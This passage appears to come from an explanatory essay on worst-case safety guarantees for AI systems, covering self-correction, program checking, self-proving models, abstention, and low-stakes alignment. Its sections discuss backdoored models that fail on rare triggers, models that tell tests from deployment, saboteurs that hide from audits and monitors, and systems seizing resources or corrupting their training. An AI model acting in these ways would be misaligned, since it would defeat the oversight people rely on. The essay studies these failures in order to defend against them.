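A developer who knows the correct answers for a random sample can check that condition with ordinary testing. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also devised a test that doesn't need correct answers. It picks random pairs of inputs and checks whether P's answers add up as the identity requires. A program that always returns 0 would pass this check, so the test also checks that adding 1 to a random input adds 1 to the remainder. To limit the chance of a wrong verdict to one in a million, Warmbrand's version uses about 13,100 checks of the first kind and 490 of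 the second. It passes programs that fail on at most one input in 432 and rejects those that fail on an eighth or more of inputs.

Functions that allow this kind of correction are random self-reducible, meaning their value at any input can be computed easily from their values at random inputs. Lipton showed that polynomials over finite number systems have this property. A polynomial of degree d needs d + 1 queries, so the probability that a round gives a wrong answer is at most d + 1 times the failure rate. If P is right on 99% of inputs, one round is right at least three-quarters of the time for any degree up to 24. Warmbrand's list also includes multiplying whole numbers and multiplying matrices over a finite field.

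According to *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024), Goldwasser and Micali first defined the property to show that if a mathematical problem is hard in the worst case, an encryption scheme based on it is hard to break on average. For over four decades, experts had to find the necessary identities by hand. The paper presents a program that looks for them by running other programs on random values, fitting candidate identities to the results and formally verifying them. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) applies the property to security and gives a version of the two-query method that calculates P(x + r) − P(r).

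### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Self-correction can also defeat some of the backdoors that no efficient test can detect (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*). The paper's method queries the model at random points from the whole input space, where the model is mostly right. Randomised smoothing doesn't help here, because whoever plants the backdoor can make the model wrong on every input in a small ball around a chosen one. Every noisy copy then gets the same wrong answer, and the average accuracy hardly changes.

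Its main assumption is about the task, not the model. Suppose the correct answers are close to a linear function of n numbers, and inputs are spread evenly over a convex region, one without holes or dents. The earlier trick can fail because x − r may lie outside the region. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two random points on a straight line with x, chosen so that each is equally likely to fall anywhere in the region. They draw a line through the model's answers at these points and read off its value at x. They repeat this with new points and take the median. The number of queries doesn't depend on n.

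The model has to be much more accurate on most inputs than the developer needs it to be on x, because extending a line magnifies errors. The theorem allows for errors growing by a factor of 20n, where n is the number of measurements in each input. If a model values houses from 100 measurements, and the developer wants every valuation to be within $2,000 of the ideal linear one, the model has to be within $1 on most houses. In a refined version, which assumes that the noise in the true prices is harmless and uses a sample of real sales, the factor grows in proportion to n^(9/10) instead of n.

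For more complicated functions, the magnification can be unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the zero function with the polynomial (1 − |x|²)^(d/2) on a ball of radius 1, where |x| is the distance from the centre. The polynomial equals 1 at the centre but is close to 0 near the surface, where almost all of the ball's volume lies in high dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions and a degree of 4, the two functions differ by less than 0.0001 on all but about 10^−22 of the ball's volume. A model that always returns 0 would look nearly perfect in tests of either function, so no method that only queries the model could tell whether the right answer at the centre is 0 or 1.

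Goldwasser and colleagues have another method for yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees, in which every component of a certain mathematical expansion is either absent or large. They also show that some structure is necessary. If the correct answers follow no pattern, a developer who queries the model learns only about the queried inputs and would do about as well by collecting fresh examples.

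### What language would need

Each of these guarantees relies on a property that rules out isolated failures. If a smooth controller fails on one input, its margin is small on all the inputs around it. If the smoothed classifier's answer changes on a new image, at least half of that image's noisy copies get a class other than the original one. If the corrected remainder for some x is usually wrong, P fails on at least a quarter of all inputs. In each case, the tests would reveal a bad worst case. The assistant with one bad phrase in a million has no such property, so its behaviour on the other phrases gives no evidence about the bad one.

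With smoothing and self-correction, the guarantee also applies to the voting procedure, not to the original system. P still fails on the same inputs when run directly.

For open-ended language, similarity in wording is a poor guide to which inputs belong together. Changing one word can make a harmless request harmful, while translating a request changes every word but keeps its meaning. A model's behaviour may not vary smoothly enough with meaning either. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question can make a harmful answer far more likely.

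A program could imitate self-correction by rewording each request in 11 random ways and following the majority of the model's decisions to answer or refuse. This would help if the model misbehaved only on an exact phrase, but it lacks the guarantee of self-correction. The random queries for the remainder of 50,000 are spread over all the numbers in the same way as those for any other number, so a good average applies to them. The rewordings of a request about explosives, however, are all about explosives, so a good average over ordinary conversations is little evidence of how the model handles them. If the request contains the factors of RSA-2048, a faithful rewording has to contain them too.

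A full analogue would need a way to construct the right response to any request from the responses to random requests, each of which is individually unrelated to the original. None of the identities above does this for essays or advice. For an agent that acts over many steps, the queries would also have to leave the world unchanged, because the agent can't send a payment 100 times and keep only the most common result.

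Narrow tasks are different because the identity is a property of the task and holds whatever system performs it. The correction used for P could also be used for an assistant that calculates remainders, if the assistant is right often enough on random numbers and earlier queries don't affect its later answers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether broader families of functions that are common in real data have suitable structure, and whether a defender could do better by using the model's weights as well as its answers.

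## What could support a safety claim about an open-ended system without a proof about its network?

Most requests to a chat assistant have no useful identity relating their answers and no useful measure of distance between them. A developer may still be able to support a safety claim by relying on something outside the network that is easier to understand, such as a program that checks each answer, a rule for declining unfamiliar inputs, a test that the model can't distinguish from real use, or a limit on how much damage one failure can do.

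### Checking each answer

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. This difference made the RSA-2048 trigger hard for testers to find, but it helps a developer who needs to check a model's factorization of a number. A short program can multiply the proposed factors and reject a wrong answer without any information about how the model works or which inputs it fails on.

Computer scientists call this program checking. Many checkers use random numbers and have a small chance of error. Suppose a model multiplies two square matrices, A and B, and returns C. The checker picks a column r of random zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is right, the two always match. If C is wrong anywhere, they differ at least half the time, so twenty independent checks miss a wrong answer less than one time in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows, one check takes about 300 million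 multiplications, while computing the product by the standard method takes a trillion. The chance of error comes only from the checker's random numbers, so an adversary can't increase it by choosing the matrices.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, extend this approach to answers that are hard to check without help. Their "Self-Proving" model gives an answer and then tries to prove it to a fixed verifier V, a program that people write by hand. V may question the model over several rounds before it accepts or rejects. V must be complete, which means that for every input, some prover can convince it of the right answer. It must also be sound:

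for every input x, every wrong answer y and every prover, V accepts y with a probability of at most s

Soundness is a worst-case guarantee that holds even against a model with unlimited computing power and access to V's code. Amit and colleagues define a model's verifiability as how often V accepts its answers, averaged over an input distribution. If V accepts a share β of the model's answers, at least a share β − s of all the model's answers are right.

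They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. The model gives its answer y along with two more whole numbers, a and b, which may be negative. V checks that y divides both inputs, x₁ and x₂, and that

a · x₁ + b · x₂ = y

Every common divisor of x₁ and x₂ divides the left side, so it also divides y and can't be larger than y. For 84 and 60, the model can prove the answer 12 with a = −2 and b = 3, since −168 + 180 = 12. It can't prove the answer 6, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 60 is a multiple of 12. V never accepts a wrong answer to this problem, so s is 0.

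The researchers trained a small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, in several ways and tested it on 1,000 new pairs of numbers:

| Training | Right answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None attempted |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

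With the second kind of training, V rejects more than a third of the answers, although nearly all of them are right. It rejects 2.6% of even the best model's answers. But V never accepts a wrong answer, even on numbers unlike those in training. An attacker who knows the model's weak points can stop it from giving a usable answer, but can't make V accept a wrong one.

The verifier V has to run whenever someone uses the model. Amit and colleagues report that many developers have since trained models by rewarding answers that a verifier accepts. This can improve average performance, but a developer who then releases the model without the verifier has no guarantee about any particular answer.

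The method also needs a precise definition of a right answer. In theory, interactive proofs exist for any yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, although producing the proof may be infeasible. Amit and colleagues' definitions also allow several right answers, or answers that are close enough by some numerical measure. But nobody has a precise definition of good advice or a harmless essay. Even a proven answer can do harm if the definition leaves something out. For example, a proof that a program sorts a list correctly doesn't show that it keeps the list private.

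Each task needs its own verifier and, with current training methods, its own model. A developer could replace the verifier V with a second learned model that judges any kind of answer. Some proposals do this, including debate, in which two models argue for different answers before a judge. But a learned judge has its own worst case, and the proof of soundness no longer applies.

### Answering only when the evidence settles the answer

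If nobody can check a system's answers, the system could answer only when its training data settles the question, and otherwise say "I don't know". *Reliable prediction*, a page on an alignment wiki, considers this approach for a system that predicts what a person would say. When its prediction is unreliable, the system asks the person and uses the reply as training data.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives this idea a strict form. An adversary may choose every input, and with high probability, every answer the learner gives must be accurate. The learner may instead say "I don't know" a limited number of times, and each time it then sees the right answer.

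In one of their examples, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second regular is there to keep the peace. The owner doesn't know who either is. With 20 regulars, there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs. The learner keeps a list of every pair that fits what has happened so far. If all the listed pairs give the same prediction for tonight's group, the learner makes that prediction. If they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", and the evening's outcome rules out at least one pair. Its predictions are therefore never wrong, and it outputs "I don't know" at most 379 times, even though the regulars can form more than a million groups.

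This guarantee covers the worst case without checking every input, but only if the true rule is on the list. If two troublemakers come to the bar, for example, the learner may make confident mistakes. The list also has to be short for the guarantee to be useful. Suppose a learner knows that exactly one of a million phrases makes an assistant fail, but not which one. An adversary could make the learner say "I don't know" 999,999 times.

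Some simple kinds of rule also require many "I don't know" answers. If the correct answer is "yes" only when certain of n conditions hold, a learner that is not allowed to guess may have to say "I don't know" about 2^(n/2) times. For 100 conditions, that is about 10^15 times, while a learner that may guess can learn the rule with at most 101 mistakes. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies learners that may make a few mistakes in order to say "I don't know" less often.

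### A theorem for arbitrary test inputs

In 2020, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues proved a guarantee in *Beyond Perturbations* that allows a small share of mistakes but holds however the inputs change. Suppose each input has a right answer of yes or no, given by an unknown rule f from a known class. The learner fits a rule h to n labelled examples of ordinary inputs. An adversary, which may know f, h and the learning algorithm, then takes n fresh ordinary inputs and replaces as many as it likes with its own. The learner sees the whole batch without the right answers and decides which inputs to answer.

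The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the learner answers at most a share ε of the batch wrongly, and would decline at most a share ε of the original ordinary inputs, where

ε = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. If each rule labels points inside some interval on a line "yes" and all other points "no", d is 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. With a million labelled examples, a million test inputs and δ at 1%, ε is about 0.9%.

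The algorithm starts with h assigned to answer every input in the batch. It then looks for another rule in the class that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the batch. If it finds one, it declines every input on which the two disagree. It repeats this with the remaining inputs until no such rule is left.

Suppose h still answered more than a fraction ε of the batch incorrectly when the algorithm stopped. The true rule f agrees with h on the training examples and disagrees with it on those errors, so the algorithm would have found f, or another such rule, and continued. The algorithm also never declines a training example. Fresh ordinary inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, so it is unlikely to decline many of them.

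The learner needs to see the batch because an adversary can defeat any filter fixed in advance by finding one input that causes an error and sending it a million times. Each copy looks ordinary by itself, but a million copies are suspicious when the training data contained nothing like them. The bound r · A(D) was useless in this case, but the theorem still limits the share of wrong answers. However, the learner may decline to answer almost all inputs if nearly all of them differ from the training data.

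The guarantee still limits only the share of errors, so it can't rule out a single catastrophic one. In the example with intervals, it allows more than 9,000 wrong answers in the batch of a million, and the answer to an input containing the factors of RSA-2048 could be one of them. Reducing ε to one in a million would take about 190 trillion labelled examples and as many test inputs. When conditions don't change, about three million ordinary tests without a failure give a bound of the same size. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes, the required number of examples must grow with 1/ε², so a better algorithm could not avoid this growth.

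The restrictions on the class matter even more for a language model. If the class had a VC dimension of a billion, getting ε down to 1% would take about 10^15 labelled examples under the formula. The theorem also assumes that some rule in the class is always right. If the best rule errs once in a million on both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee that its error rate and its rate of declining ordinary inputs are both below about one in 2,800. A chat assistant also has to reply before it has seen the whole batch. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that such a system could run the check daily and flag suspicious inputs afterwards, which helps only if the harm has not happened by then.

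*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) describes a learner that accepts or rejects the deployment distribution as a whole. The learner compares labelled training examples with unlabelled deployment inputs. If it accepts, its classifier will, with high probability, have a low error rate in deployment. The learner must also usually accept when the training and deployment distributions are the same, so it can't satisfy the definition by rejecting everything. The method assumes nothing about the deployment inputs, but it does restrict the training inputs. For classifiers with a flat boundary and for decision trees, for example, the training inputs have to follow a Gaussian distribution or consist of uniformly random bits.

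Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the approach to some neural networks. They give the example of a car that learns to predict collisions in a big city and then drives in the suburbs. If the comparison passes, the car's error in the suburbs is at most slightly above the sum of the lowest training error that any network in the class can reach and the lowest combined error on both distributions. This would be useful evidence about the car's average error, but it would not rule out a fatal mistake at a particular junction.

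### Making tests indistinguishable from use

The statistical bounds for unchanged conditions could also apply in deployment if a model couldn't tell a test from real use. Test inputs could then differ from real ones, as long as the model couldn't act on the difference.

To make this precise, let D be the test distribution and Q the deployment distribution. Consider every yes-or-no question that the model and the failure checker together could answer about an input. For each question, compare how often the answer is "yes" in tests and in use, and let η be the largest difference. "Does the model fail on this input?" is one of these questions, so

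A(Q) ≤ A(D) + η

Total variation distance gives a bound of the same form, but it counts every difference between the distributions, including those that no feasible computation could detect. Real conversations almost never repeat test conversations word for word, so the total variation distance between the two may be close to 1 even if η is tiny.

A developer who wants a failure rate below one in a million has to show that η is also below one in a million. This is much harder than showing that a detector does badly. In Williams and colleagues' best simulation of programming work, a model asked to pick the real continuation chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, very close to chance. But an η of one in a million could change that figure by as little as 0.00005 percentage points. Measuring that change would take about a trillion comparisons, and the result would apply only to that detector,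 because a more capable model might use a cue that the detector ignored.

Some cues, such as next year's news or newly published factors of RSA-2048, don't exist until after the tests end. Others depend on the model having real power. A test can offer a model a fake opportunity to take over a data centre, but the model may find that the data centre doesn't exist if it can check its surroundings. Giving the test real consequences would make it more convincing but also more dangerous. A developer may also have to use private conversations and copies of customers' systems to make the tests realistic.

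Random inspection avoids the problem of imitation. If a developer randomly selects one in 100 real answers for inspection after the model has produced them, the model's answers can't depend on which ones will be inspected. The inspected answers are then a fair sample of deployment so far. However, a single catastrophic answer would have a 99% chance of going uninspected. To stop every such answer, the developer would have to inspect every answer before it took effect, and the inspector would need to recognise the danger.

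### Limiting the damage

A developer can also make individual failures less important. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano argues that distribution shift matters little when every decision is low-stakes, because the system can learn from new situations as it meets them and doesn't have to anticipate them.

His argument compares the system with one that always decides well. Let U_t(y) be the expected value of the future if the system outputs y at step t and decides well from then on. If its actual output is y_t and the good output is y*_t, the loss at step t is

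U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)

If value is measured assuming good decisions from that point on, the value after the actual decision at step t equals the value before the next decision, so the losses at successive steps add up to the total shortfall. Each loss comes from a real input, so training can reduce it directly. For suitably simple (convex) loss functions, results about online learning bound the total by Christiano's target of about ρ · k · √T, but neural networks don't have such losses.

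Suppose one decision can cost at most $10 (ρ) and retraining lags 1,000 decisions behind (k). Ignoring constant factors, the limit on the total loss is $100 million after 100 million decisions (T), an average of $1 per decision. After ten billion decisions, the limit is $1 billion, an average of 10 cents per decision. The system can fail on any input and stay within these limits if it learns from its failures quickly enough.

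The $10 limit is a worst-case claim, but it concerns the safeguards around the system, such as spending limits, delays and permissions. Engineers can inspect or formally verify a program that blocks payments above $10 much more easily than they can verify a language model. They also have to consider all the copies running at once, because if a million copies respond to the same trigger in one afternoon, their combined losses may be very large before anyone can retrain the model.

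Low stakes also require that the systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. And somebody has to recognise bad decisions, since retraining on a mistaken judgement doesn't correct them. Christiano warns that a situation could deteriorate in thousands of small steps that humans don't understand. The spending limit would still work throughout, and the average in the developers' records might look good.

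This approach stops the system from doing some of the things people might want it for. A developer can require approval before an agent deletes a database or changes the controls of a power station, but this makes the agent slower. The decisions are still high-stakes if people approve the agent's requests without understanding them.

### Does anyone need a worst-case guarantee?

In 2018, Christiano aimed to exclude only malign failures, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal. He thought a strong overseer could realistically recognise such a failure from an input and the model's output. The aim would then be a model that never produces an output the overseer would call catastrophic. He thought other researchers were pessimistic partly because they imagined models much smarter than their overseers. He expected each of his proposed methods to be difficult, but hoped that together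 they might succeed.

The commenter doubted that developers using adversarial training could know whether they had found every failure. Even if they removed every malign failure, they might still lack a strong argument that none remained. The commenter nevertheless supported the research, because removing some failures is worthwhile even without a guarantee.

Output checking answers this objection where it is available. V rejects every wrong greatest common divisor a model gives, so nobody needs a list of the inputs that produce them. Christiano's hope depends on an overseer that likewise rejects every catastrophic output. Recognising a catastrophe may well be easier than judging whether an essay is good, but the overseer, unlike V, has no proof of soundness.

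Others think that good average performance and regular correction are enough. A later commenter on *Low stakes alignment* argues that existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem, but doesn't expect anything close to a formal proof. The commenter also notes that AI risk scenarios now rely more on deceptive systems that change the world abruptly and irreversibly. Those scenarios are high-stakes by definition, so they may require a stronger guarantee even if the commenter is right about the low-stakes problem.

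The two sides may therefore disagree less about statistics than about which decisions AI systems will make. Suppose people use a system a billion times a day and it fails once in a million uses. If safeguards limit the damage from each failure to $100, the expected loss is at most $100,000 a day, which a large company could treat as a running cost. If one failure could disable a country's power grid, even a failure rate of one in a trillion would mean a disaster about every three years. Showing that the rate is that low would take about three trillion tests without a failure, under conditions that never changed. The developer of such a system must either find a guarantee that doesn't come from counting failures or remove the system's ability to do that much damage.

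### What developers claimed in 2026

The claims OpenAI published in 2026 about simulated deployment concern averages. Even the upper bound for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, about one in 35,000 conversations, is a bound on their overall rate. A model could stay within this bound and still fail every time it meets a rare trigger.

Anthropic's researchers made a different kind of claim, that an audit before release can catch an overt saboteur. If an audit could reliably detect whether a model was disposed to sabotage, we could infer something about its behaviour in untested situations, which would be closer to excluding malign failures in the worst case. But the evidence was the blind exercise with three planted saboteurs. Three is too few to establish a high detection rate, and the exercise provides little information about a model that has learned to hide its intentions.

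A developer could combine results like these in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose an audit leaves a 1% chance that a model is a saboteur, and a separate monitor stops 99% of attempted sabotage in tests. If a saboteur would make one attempt, multiplying the two gives a one in 10,000 chance of successful sabotage. This assumes that the monitor works equally well against a saboteur that has passed the audit, which neither test has checked. A saboteur able to deceive the audit may also be able to deceive the monitor, and then the chance could be close to 1%.

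None of these claims is a worst-case bound on the model's behaviour. If the safety case also included a verified payment system that capped total spending at $100, whatever the model requested, the developer would have a worst-case bound on losses through payments. That bound would not cover harm the model could do by other means, such as giving dangerous advice.
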